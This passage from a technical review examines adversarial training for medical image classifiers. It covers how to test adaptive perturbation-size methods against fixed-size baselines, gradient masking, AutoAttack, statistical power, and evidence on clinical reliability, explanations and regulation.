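| AMAT | Loss on the attacked image, against a fixed threshold | No upper limit in the printed rule |
| DPAAT | Loss increase, against the batch average | From negative values to 2ε |
| Fakorede and colleagues | Gap between output probabilities on the clean image | 0.56ε to 1.79ε at α = 0.58 |
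| Zhao and colleagues | Rank of confidence within the batch | 0.5ε to 1.5ε |

A medical version could avoid negative perturbation sizes by combining DPAAT's loss increase with one of the bounded rules. It would still give the least protection to images that are hard for the network to classify.

### Medical work since DPAAT

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of DPAAT. There also seems to be no medical classification method from 2025 or 2026 that uses each image's loss to set its perturbation size. Mouton and colleagues, for example, used the same limit for every image in a training run. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues write that adversarial training methods usually sacrifice clean performance, and their own method relies on data augmentation.

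The closest recent method is SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, which adjusts the length of the attack step but keeps ε fixed. They lowered ε to 3/255 for the greyscale images of TissueMNIST, to keep the changes hard to see and avoid altering the true label, and kept the 8/255 of earlier work for their other datasets. Neither loss nor confidence can show whether a change alters the true label. A network can be confident about an image, and its output can barely change under attack, because it fails to detect the faint structure on which the diagnosis depends. DPAAT would then allow a perturbation large enough to erase that structure.

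## How should a claimed improvement be tested?

An adaptive perturbation size is an improvement only if no fixed size does as well. To test this, researchers need models trained at a series of fixed sizes for comparison, attacks strong enough to expose the remaining errors, and enough test images to distinguish a gain from chance. None of the medical studies of IMA, AMAT and DPAAT has all three.

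### The trade-off curve

The basic test, which Balaji and colleagues applied to IAAT, is to train the same network on the same images at a range of fixed perturbation sizes, from one too small to add much robustness to one that clearly damages clean accuracy. Plotting each model's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy under the same attack gives the trade-off curve. The adaptive model is an improvement only if it lies beyond this curve, with higher clean accuracy than any equally robust fixed-size model. If it lies on the curve, a different fixed size would have given the same result.

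On a plot of robust accuracy against clean accuracy, a claimed improvement should at least beat the straight line between two models trained with neighbouring fixed perturbation sizes. A hospital could run both models and pick one at random for each image. The expected clean accuracy would then be the average of the two models' clean accuracies, weighted by how often each is picked, and the expected robust accuracy would be at least the same weighted average of their robust accuracies.

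Showing that an adaptive method beats training at one fixed perturbation size proves little, because that size may be a bad choice. On the COVID-19 CT slices, IMA beat training at a fixed size of 20 by more than 60 points at attack size 5, but it did no better than training at a fixed size of 10. Li and colleagues compared DPAAT with fixed-size training at only one size, 0.3.

The comparison of IMA's caps on CIFAR-10 left out fixed perturbation sizes below 1, but another table in the IMA paper includes 0.5, so we can draw a rough curve. The last row below is calculated for a mix that uses the model trained at 0.5 for 85% of images and the one trained at 1.0 for the rest, which gives the same clean accuracy as IMA.

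| Training (L2 size) | Clean | Attack size 0.5 | Attack size 1.0 | Attack size 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.5 | 89.10% | 65.61% | 33.23% | 11.29% |
| Fixed 1.0 | 83.25% | 66.69% | 46.11% | 26.16% |
| Fixed 1.5 | 75.80% | 62.74% | 48.35% | 33.80% |
| IMA | 88.22% | 65.82% | 39.80% | 20.50% |
| Random mixture | 88.22% | 65.8% | 35.2% | 13.5% |

IMA has no advantage over the mixture at attack size 0.5, but it is 4.6 points better at 1.0 and 7 points better at 1.5. This result is more favourable than the one on the CT slices. The advantage could still shrink, because a single model trained at 0.6 or 0.7 might beat the mixture. IMA also started from a network pretrained on clean images, and the paper doesn't report that the fixed-size models did.

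A new method and its baseline also need the same tuning effort. Ma and Liang tried ten values of AMAT's step size for detecting blood cells but only three fixed perturbation sizes (1, 10 and 15), with nothing between 1 and 10. For locating landmarks on skull X-rays, they tried fixed sizes of 1, 3 and 5. Size 1 gave the lowest error of the three on clean images, averaging 1.81 mm, compared with 1.77 mm for AMAT. When the best value is at the end of the tested range, the range should be extended. A size of 0.5 might have closed the 0.04 mm gap.

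A fair test also accounts for computation. An AMAT epoch on heart scans took 480 seconds, nearly the same as the 476 for fixed-size training. DPAAT probably attacks each image twice, so a fair baseline would also get the extra computation, for example 14 PGD steps instead of 7.

### What a single score can hide

Ma and Liang chose AMAT's step size using one number:

score = √( clean accuracy × average accuracy over attack sizes from 0 to ε_max )

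The average is the area under the curve of accuracy against attack size, divided by ε_max. Two hypothetical models, each with accuracy that falls linearly as the attack grows, illustrate the problem.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy at ε_max | 30% | 55% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 67.5% |
| Score | 73.5% | 73.5% |

The two models have equal scores, although model B makes twice as many errors on clean images. Suppose half the test images show melanomas and half show naevi, and model A classifies 90% of each correctly. If model B also classifies 90% of the naevi correctly, it finds only 70% of the melanomas. On clean images from 10,000 people, 500 of whom have melanoma, model A would miss 50 cancers and model B would miss 150.

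The ranking also depends on ε_max, the size of the largest attack. If it were halved, model A would score 82.2% and model B 76.8%. For most of their tasks, Ma and Liang set ε_max so that the ordinary network's performance fell to almost zero. Their choice therefore reflects how fragile that network is rather than how large a change a hospital is likely to encounter.

They chose some of their settings based on very small differences in the score. On the prostate scans, with a validation set of two scans, a step of 3 scored 78.90% and a step of 1 scored 78.84%. They chose 3, although its Dice index on clean images was 0.8 points lower.

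In the IMA paper, Ma and Liang reject average accuracy as a measure of robustness, because a small loss on clean images can bring a much larger gain under attack. It would be safer to set a minimum sensitivity and specificity on clean images, and then compare robustness among the models that meet both minimums. Studies should also report robust accuracy at several attack sizes. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports it at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, whereas many studies use only 8/255.

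### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead PGD to them, so the network looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the other partly. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't show the problem.

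They list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Raising ε doesn't make the attack succeed more often.
- Some images withstand the attack even with no limit on ε.

In each case, an attack with more freedom or information does no better than one with less, so the attack must be failing. The TRADES network for COVID-19 CT slices showed the fourth sign, since its accuracy rose with attack size. Three networks in the 2025 skin-cancer benchmark showed a related oddity, as they were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images.

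A network can have obfuscated gradients without showing any of these five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test.

Masking can also appear by chance. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, a different team from the one behind DPAAT, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs gave these results:

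| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack (black-box) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Anyone using only clean accuracy and PGD would choose the second network, which is about half as robust as the first. At these settings, with batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs showed masking. All ten did with batches of 128, and none did with batches of 512. A weaker penalty, a higher learning rate and more classes also made masking more likely.

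This is a reason to check DPAAT, whose synchronisation loss resembles the TRADES penalty and which Li and colleagues trained with batches of only 32. Their low learning rate and three classes are reasons for less concern, but nobody can tell from the published results, which include no black-box attack.

In the IMA paper, Ma and Liang tested for gradient masking with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, and concluded that IMA doesn't mask gradients. They used 100 images from each of three non-medical collections. With so few images, the margin of error is about 10 points, which is small enough to rule out severe masking on those collections but not moderate masking. They report no such test on the CT slices.

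### What AutoAttack contains

Croce and Hein trace many failures of PGD to its fixed step length, which may suit one network but not another, and to the usual cross-entropy loss, which becomes flat when a network is extremely confident. If the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the computed gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. They divided one CIFAR-10 network's outputs by a constant before calculating the probabilities, which doesn't change any of the network's predictions, and PGD then found far more adversarial examples.

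AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it withstands all of them:

- APGD with cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that sets its own step length. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best image found so far.
- Targeted APGD aims for particular wrong classes and uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
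- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack is a black-box method that changes square patches at random and keeps changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries per image.

Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack run for 100 steps. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test over 50 models from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

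Many medical tasks have too few classes for the standard version. A logit, z, is the network's score for a class before conversion to a probability. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on, the basic DLR loss is

DLR = −( z_y − highest logit of any wrong class ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The denominator of AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss uses the third-highest logit, so the loss is undefined when the only classes are benign and malignant. The targeted version also uses the fourth-highest logit, so it can't be used with the three lesion types in the DPAAT study. A researcher can replace the DLR loss with the Carlini–Wagner loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which works with two classes. A medical paper that reports AutoAttack results on two or three classes should say which parts of the attack it ran and what it changed.

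Recent papers still treat AutoAttack as the normal starting point. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing with it an unwritten rule, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark for robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness results depend heavily on how the attack is configured and implemented.

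*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results are sensitive to image resolution, which matters for clinical images much larger than CIFAR-10 photographs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes reliable evaluation as contested and still evolving.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test. A fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence, so a strong evaluation also includes an attack designed for the one under test. Researchers call this an "adaptive attack", which is unrelated to adaptive perturbation sizes. In a 2019 checklist that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still cites, Carlini and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and proof that the attacks have converged.

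Athalye and colleagues show how to attack defences that disrupt the gradient. If a defence rounds pixel values, as Cai and colleagues' did, the gradient through the rounding is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore keeps the rounding when calculating the network's output but ignores it when calculating the gradient. This approximate gradient is usually good enough because rounding changes the image only slightly. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

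Testing IMA, AMAT and DPAAT requires neither trick, because these methods change only the training and produce an ordinary network. A tailored attack would target whatever the training might have distorted. For DPAAT, it could try several step lengths and losses, including the difference between outputs that the synchronisation loss uses. It could also reuse adversarial examples from a network trained at a fixed perturbation size. If any of these attacks lowers accuracy more than standard PGD does, the published robust accuracy is too high.

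### Could the gap be luck?

A test set is a sample, so a measured accuracy has a margin of error. For accuracy p on n independent images, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

An accuracy of 70% on the DPAAT study's 897 images has a 95% margin of error of ±3 points. For the 299 images of one lesion type, the margin at the same accuracy is ±5.2 points. IMA's clean accuracy of 91.25% on 400 CT slices has a margin of ±2.8 points.

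Averaged over six networks, DPAAT had a clean accuracy of 70.71% and mixed training had 70.19%. The gain of 0.52 points is about five images. (The text of the paper gives it as 0.98 points, but that is the gain over AMAT. The two figures are swapped.)

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, because both models classified the same images. Difficult images lower both scores, and that part of the error cancels out in a comparison. A paired test, such as McNemar's, therefore looks only at images on which the models disagree. If model A alone is right on b images and model B alone is right on c, the test statistic is

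z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z value beyond about ±1.96 is unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose DPAAT and mixed training disagree on 89 of the 897 images, about 10%, and DPAAT is right on 47 of them while mixed training is right on the other 42. Then z = 5/√89 = 0.53, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about two-thirds of the time. DPAAT would have needed a lead of about 19 images to reach 1.96.

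Its lead over adversarial-only training under PGD was 2.4 points, or about 21 images. That lead would pass the test if the models disagreed on 10% of the attacked images but fail if they disagreed on 20%. This is a rough guide, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the models disagreed and because the calculation treats averages over six networks as if they came from one pair of models.

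The same reasoning gives the size of test set needed. Let D be the share of images on which the models disagree and d the difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level,

n ≈ 7.85 · D / d²

If D is 0.10, detecting a 2-point difference (d = 0.02) takes about 1,960 images, more than twice as many as in the DPAAT test set and five times as many as in IMA's. Without pairing, at 70% accuracy, it would take about 8,200 images for each model. Even with pairing, detecting a 0.52-point gain would take about 29,000 images, nearly three times as many as in all of HAM10000.

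Only images with the disease count when comparing the sensitivity of two models. If the models disagreed on 10% of melanomas, a study would need about 2,000 melanomas to detect a 2-point difference in the share found.

### Repeated training runs

Training the same method twice can give different results, because the networks start from different random weights or see the images in a different order. The two TRADES runs above show how large the difference can be, and a larger test set doesn't remove it. A paired test on one network per method can show that one of those two networks is better, but not that its method would produce the better network again if both were retrained.

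A claimed improvement should be tested by training each method several times with different seeds and reporting every run. Suppose runs of one method typically vary by a standard deviation of 1 point. Single runs of two equally good methods could then differ by 2.8 points by chance. With five runs of each, that margin falls to about 1.5 points for the difference between the averages. Testing six architectures, as in the DPAAT study, shows whether a gain carries over to other networks, but not how much each result would vary if the training were repeated.

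### Splitting by patient or lesion

All these calculations assume independent images, but HAM10000 contains several images of some lesions. If one photograph of a mole is in the training set and another is in the test set, the network may recognise the mole without having learned much about melanoma. This overlap could also inflate robust accuracy, because training has already pushed the decision boundary away from a nearly identical image.

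Li and colleagues took their numbers of training and test images from an earlier paper and don't say whether they kept photographs of the same lesion in the same set. Ma and Liang split the CT slices for IMA at random and don't mention patients. For AMAT, they split the MRI collections by whole scan, which kept neighbouring slices together but left at most 35 scans of any organ for testing.

Related images also make the margin of error larger than the formula suggests. If each patient contributes m images and ρ is the correlation between a model's errors on images of the same patient, the effective number of images is

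n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

The IMA paper doesn't report how many patients its 400 test slices came from. For illustration, suppose they came from 40 patients with ten slices each, and ρ were 0.5. The test set would then be equivalent to about 73 independent images, and the interval would widen from ±2.8 points to ±6.5. Researchers who know which images come from the same patient can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole patients, with all their images, and recalculating the difference between the models each time.

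## Does adversarial training make a classifier more reliable in clinical use?

Adversarial training makes medical classifiers harder to fool with small perturbations, but there is much less evidence that it makes them more reliable in other ways. In one comparison, it helped with noise and contrast changes, but not with blur or rotation. On 22,433 chest X-rays from another institution, it did not improve on ordinary training. One study found that it makes a network's gradients easier for radiologists to interpret, but didn't test whether this improves diagnosis.

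### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Han and colleagues report that adversarial training need not reduce clean accuracy. In their 2021 study, they trained a ResNet-50 separately on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, 6,691 image patches from 888 lung CT scans, and 3,081 slices from 917 knee MRI scans. They generated the training attacks using ten-step PGD with an L∞ perturbation size of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. With ordinary batch normalisation, adversarial training lowered AUC clearly on CT and MRI and less on X-rays. The loss largely disappeared when the network had separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images.

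For each channel of a network's intermediate output, batch normalisation calculates

output = s · (z − μ)/σ + b

Here z is the incoming value, and μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. During training, the network computes μ and σ over the batch; after training, it uses their stored averages. The network learns the scale s and the shift b.

Han and colleagues keep two sets of these four values, one for clean images and one for attacked images. Both kinds of image pass through the same convolutional filters. Training minimizes the sum of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked images, each calculated with its own set of values.

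Their explanation for why this preserves accuracy starts with an approximation of the loss after a small change δ to the image:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L + ½ δᵀHδ

H contains the second derivatives of the loss. The two added terms are large where the loss is steep or sharply curved, so adversarial training flattens the loss. This makes the network harder to attack but also less sensitive to the useful, fragile features that Tsipras and colleagues describe. With two sets of values, the flattening affects the shared filters and the attacked set, but not the clean set.

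A small experiment in the preprint by Han and colleagues supports this explanation. In a network with one hidden layer, stronger training attacks shrank the scales in the attacked set but did not change those in the clean set. The clean set can apparently keep using channels that the attacked set suppresses.

The next table compares ordinary training with adversarial training using separate normalisation, on clean chest X-rays.

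| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.798 → 0.853 | 72.7% → 74.3% | 75.7% → 80.9% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.937 → 0.927 | 88.1% → 92.8% | 88.1% → 83.1% |
| Consolidation | 0.918 → 0.936 | 93.7% → 90.6% | 80.6% → 84.1% |
| Pneumonia | 0.857 → 0.794 | 100% → 100% | 72.7% → 58.8% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.808 → 0.818 | 78.7% → 80.0% | 75.6% → 77.2% |
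| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.865 → 0.791 | 71.4% → 56.9% | 79.5% → 99.5% |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.912 → 0.931 | 78.1% → 79.7% | 87.0% → 89.1% |

The average AUC fell only slightly, from 0.871 to 0.864. The AUC was also nearly the same on lung CT (0.952 and 0.955) and for all three grades of knee ligament injury. None of the differences was statistically significant, so Han and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network are equally accurate.

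That conclusion is too strong for the X-rays. The test set had only 202 images, and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. The two sensitivities for pneumothorax are almost exactly 5/7 and 4/7, which suggests that only seven test images showed it. With five out of seven, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 29% to 96%, much wider than the published 63.6% to 79.2%, so a test this small could easily miss a serious loss.

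Han and colleagues also trained networks on 1% and 10% of the CheXpert images. For enlarged heart, oedema and pneumothorax, the adversarially trained network with a single set of values did about as well with a tenth of the images as with all of them, so more data alone didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy for these findings. The network with two sets kept improving with more images.

### A network with two modes

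Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal showed on everyday photographs that separate normalisation can hide a loss of robustness (*Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, 2022). An adapter is a small group of parameters that a network keeps separately for each kind of input while sharing the rest.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 whose duplicated normalisation layers shared means and standard deviations but had separate scales and shifts did as well as one with everything separate. Networks whose normalisation doesn't use batch averages still lost their robustness unless their scales and shifts were separate. The benefit therefore comes from separating these learned parameters, and a mismatch in the stored averages can't be the main explanation.

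They then tried a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They duplicated only its classification token, a list of 768 learned numbers that the network processes together with the image. The network runs in a clean mode with one token and in a robust mode with the other. The attack in the last column is 40-step PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.64% | 0% |
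| Adversarial-only training | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Mixed training, nothing separate | 82.37% | 0% |
| Separate tokens, clean mode | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Separate tokens, robust mode | 77.69% | 49.87% |

The clean mode is more accurate than an ordinarily trained network but has almost no robustness. The robust mode has about the same clean accuracy as a network given only adversarial training. The trade-off remains, and someone has to choose the mode for each image without knowing whether an attacker has altered it. Averaging the two tokens gives a single network, but changing the weights of the average still trades clean accuracy for robustness.

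Han and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy with the clean set of values, but they don't state which set they used to test robustness. If they used the attacked set, they haven't shown that any single way of running the network is both accurate and robust. Their perturbations were about a third as large as those used on ImageNet, so the network may have kept some robustness with the clean set. Attacking the network while it uses the clean set would show whether it did.

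### Noise, contrast, blur and rotation

Most changes to clinical images are accidental. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared adversarial training with the simpler approach of adding the expected changes to the training images. They used the 5,856 children's X-rays in PneumoniaMNIST, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, and averaged the results over ten network architectures.

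They tested five changes: random noise with a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels, stronger contrast, blur, rotation by up to 90 degrees, and tilt. For each change, they trained networks with 20% to 100% of the training images altered. They trained another network entirely on images attacked with SPSA at 8/255.

The adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one on noisy and high-contrast images. On rotated, tilted and blurred images, its errors rose much as the ordinary network's did. This is to be expected, since adversarial training only protects a small region around each image. Rotating an X-ray can change individual pixel values by far more than 8/255, which puts the rotated copy well outside that region.

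Altering 20% of the training images gave better protection against rotation, tilt and blur, with no noticeable loss on clean images. Chuah and colleagues also trained networks with all five changes, each applied to a tenth of the images, and tested them on random combinations. On the X-rays, the error rate was 9.9 points lower than with ordinary training, and on 500 by 500 pixel breast ultrasound images it was 5.2 points lower. The p-value for the X-rays, 0.000977 (1/1,024), is the smallest that their test can give with ten pairs, so all ten architectures must have improved.

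The comparison gives the simpler approach an advantage, because those networks were trained on the same kinds of change, at the same strength, as those used in the test. The adversarially trained network wasn't trained on any of them. Chuah and colleagues also didn't test any of the networks under attack, so their results don't show whether training on ordinary changes protects against an attacker. A hospital that expects blurred images should train its classifier on them, but it can't rely on this to stop fraud.

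As more test images were altered, the ordinary network's precision (the share of positive results that are correct) tended to fall, while its recall stayed high. It therefore raised more false alarms but missed few additional cases of pneumonia. This is a shift towards positive results, which Chuah and colleagues mistakenly interpret as a shift towards negative ones.

On everyday photographs, adversarial training can make a network less tolerant of degraded images. Rebuffi and colleagues tested their transformer on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other defects. Accuracy was 64.5% after ordinary training and 55.4% after adversarial-only training. A weighted average of the clean and robust tokens reached 70.1%, although they chose the weights for the best results on a group of test sets that included this one. Adversarial-only training did raise accuracy on sketches,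 from 34.4% to 40.1%, so robustness to attack doesn't predict how a network will cope with other changes.

### Images from another hospital

Han and colleagues trained their chest X-ray networks only on CheXpert, then tested them on 22,433 images from 6,187 patients in ChestX-ray8, which comes from a different institution, the US National Institutes of Health. The adversarially trained network with separate normalisation had a higher AUC than the one with a single set of normalisation values, and came close to the ordinary network. It was slightly worse than the ordinary network at detecting an enlarged heart, oedema and atelectasis.

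The result for an enlarged heart is a warning, because adversarial training had improved the AUC for this finding by 5.5 points on the CheXpert test set. That gain may have been due to chance, since the test set was small, or to features specific to CheXpert. Han and colleagues suggest that the external results were weaker because pixel intensities differ between the collections and because robust learning needs more data. The external test shows that adversarial training can avoid a large loss in performance at another hospital, but it gives no reason to adopt the method to improve external generalisation.

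AUC also leaves out much of what matters at a new hospital. It can stay the same when every score is lower there, but a cutoff chosen at the original hospital would then miss more disease. If every score is higher, the same cutoff would raise more false alarms.

The two collections also differ in how common each finding is. The labels mark oedema in 27% of CheXpert images and 2% of ChestX-ray8 images. If the adversarially trained network kept its CheXpert sensitivity and specificity for oedema, about two-thirds of its positive results would be correct at the CheXpert rate but only a tenth at the ChestX-ray8 rate, so a doctor would need to interpret a positive result very differently in the two settings.

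For this reason, an external test should also report calibration, or whether the predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. For example, if a network gives a set of images an 80% probability of oedema, about 80% of them should show it. Han and colleagues don't report calibration or break down their results by age or sex. The average patient was 61 in CheXpert and 47 in ChestX-ray8, so results by age would have been especially useful.

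*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, the 2020 study mentioned earlier, uses "adversarial" in a different sense. Its classifier learns to fool a second network during training. This improved performance across clinics, according to Chuah and colleagues, but it doesn't show that training on perturbed images would have the same effect.

All of these studies used existing image collections. None was a prospective trial, which would enrol patients and track how the classifier affected their diagnosis and treatment. Chuah and colleagues say their classifiers would need validation on new clinical data before clinical use.

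### Heat maps and radiologists' ratings

The clearest additional benefit of adversarial training is better saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the loss. Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate maps for 100 images from each of the study's three collections. Ratings ranged from 0 (the highlighted areas have no connection to the disease) to 5 (the map points clearly to the disease). The table shows the average ratings.

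| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, one set of values | Adversarial training, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The maps from ordinary networks were nearly useless, and the improvement is large, but even the best maps were still far from reliable. A score of 2 means a "doubtful" moderate connection and 3 means a definite but partial one, and the highest average was below 3.

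Training on noisy images didn't produce the same benefit. One radiologist rated X-ray maps at 1.14 for networks trained with weak random noise and 1.35 for those trained with strong noise, compared with 2.14 for an adversarially trained network. Han and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the loss. Under a sign-based attack, the first added term in their approximation of the loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training lowers that sum, which pushes many of the gradient's entries towards zero and leaves a cleaner map.

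One weakness of the ratings is that all six radiologists were authors of the study, according to the preprint by Han and colleagues, and one had helped to devise it. The methods section doesn't mention hiding which network produced each map, and the noisy maps from ordinary training would have been easy to recognise anyway.

The raters also used the scale very differently, with average scores for the best MRI maps ranging from 1.15 to 2.83. One radiologist scored the ordinary network's MRI maps higher (1.65) than those from adversarial training with one set of values (1.05), although the preprint states that all readers ranked the three methods in the same order. The difference between ordinary training and the best method is large enough to hold despite these problems, since it appears in every rater's scores for all three kinds of image.

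A map that highlights the disease may still not help a doctor. The doctor might have found the disease without it, or might trust a wrong diagnosis because the map looks convincing. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the maps' effect on diagnosis is an open question. Answering it would require doctors to diagnose similar cases with and without the maps.

The evidence for DPAAT's explanations is much weaker. Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a convolutional layer by their effect on the chosen diagnosis and sums them into a coarse heat map. They examined 532 skin images that the networks had classified correctly and published "typical" maps for two networks. In these examples, the areas highlighted after DPAAT training match the lesions better than those highlighted after ordinary or adversarial-only training.

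Li and colleagues give no score for the match and didn't ask dermatologists to rate the maps. Skin lesions tend to be near the middle of the photograph, so a heat map with one large spot in the centre would look accurate on many images. Measuring how much each map overlaps with an outline of the lesion would be a better test. It should include misclassified images, because a doctor most needs an explanation when the network is wrong.

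### Images of what would change the diagnosis

A counterfactual image shows how a patient's image would have to change for the classifier to give a different diagnosis. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) generated such images for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*.

A diffusion model is a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images in many small steps. Ilanchezian and colleagues add noise to a patient's retinal photograph and then use the model to remove it. At each step, the classifier's gradient steers the image towards a chosen diagnosis, while a penalty keeps it close to the original.

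An ordinary classifier guides image editing poorly because changes too small for a doctor to notice can change its answer. In the published examples, it added barely visible lesions to images of healthy retinas, while an adversarially trained classifier added clear haemorrhages and microaneurysms (small bulges in blood vessels). The adversarially trained classifier was less accurate, so Ilanchezian and colleagues combined the two by limiting how far the direction of its gradient could differ from that of the ordinary classifier's.

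On retinal photographs, the robust classifier's accuracy was 90.03%, compared with 92.39% for the ordinary classifier, but balanced accuracy fell further, from 80.67% to 74.35%. Of the 30,166 test images, 3,161 (about 10.5%) showed disease serious enough to count as positive. These figures imply that sensitivity fell from about 66% to 55%, and specificity from 95.5% to 94.2%. The robust classifier would miss about 360 more diseased images, so it would be a poor replacement for the ordinary one in screening.

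The perturbation may explain little of this loss. The training attack on these photographs had an L2 size of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack of that size could change one of an image's 150,528 values by about two and a half grey levels, leaving the rest unchanged. The two classifiers also started from different pretrained weights and used different loss functions, and either difference could have affected accuracy.

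Experts found the generated photographs convincing. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers looked at sets of two real images and one generated image, and picked out the generated one 36.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists spotted 90.4% of the images generated by an earlier method that doesn't use a diffusion model. The ophthalmologists also did better than chance on OCT scans generated by the new method, partly because it removed signs of disease without restoring the retina's normal thickness.

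In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs for disease that needs referral. They agreed with the intended label on 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones. This sample is too small to show that real and generated images are equally clear. If accuracy on real images were 81%, the confidence interval would allow anything from about 64% to 88% on generated ones. The researchers had also selected generated images that more than five participants in the first test had mistaken for real.

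Neither test compared images made with and without the robust classifier, so the experts' results don't measure what adversarial training contributed. Much of the realism comes from the diffusion model. A realistic lesion doesn't prove that the ordinary classifier relies on such lesions, because the image also depends on the robust classifier and the diffusion model. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest using the images mainly to educate patients and train doctors. Uncertainty about what the ordinary classifier relies on matters less for those uses than for explaining a diagnosis.

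### How realistic is the attacker?

Resistance to attack is valuable only if someone might attack. *Jekyll*, a 2021 paper on medical image fraud, argues that small perturbations are ineffective in current practice because professionals still look at the images. In its example, an attacker alters a healthy X-ray so that a classifier reports disease, but a radiologist would see that the image still looks healthy.

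This objection doesn't apply to the billing and drug-trial cases that Finlayson and colleagues describe, because those cases assume that software makes the decision. They add that a positive chest X-ray can justify biopsies, further scans or surgery, which all earn more than the X-ray. If an insurer approved these procedures automatically, a fraudster would need to fool only the classifier. The risk therefore depends on how much of the decision a hospital or insurer leaves to the classifier alone.

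In an intermediate case, a classifier might put urgent X-rays at the top of a radiologist's list. An attacker who made an urgent image look normal to the classifier would delay its reading, even if the radiologist later diagnosed it correctly.

An attacker who has to fool a doctor as well as the classifier can make larger changes. *Jekyll* proposes using image-generating networks to give a patient's image the appearance of a chosen disease. Such images can be convincing, since ophthalmologists in the retinal experiment could hardly tell the generated photographs from real ones. Adversarial training can't help here, because the altered image does show signs of disease, which a good classifier should report. The digital fingerprint that Finlayson and colleagues suggest would detect both kinds of alteration, provided the camera creates it before the attacker gains access.

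### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask for protection against attacks. In the United States, a law in force since March 2023 requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that the devices are secure. The FDA's non-binding draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices includes inputs designed to cause wrong outputs among the threats to consider. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. As of October 2026, these duties don't apply to AI in medical devices, and the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products is now August 2028. Neither the FDA nor Article 15 prescribes adversarial training or a value of ε, so a manufacturer that uses the method has to choose the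 perturbation size and justify it.
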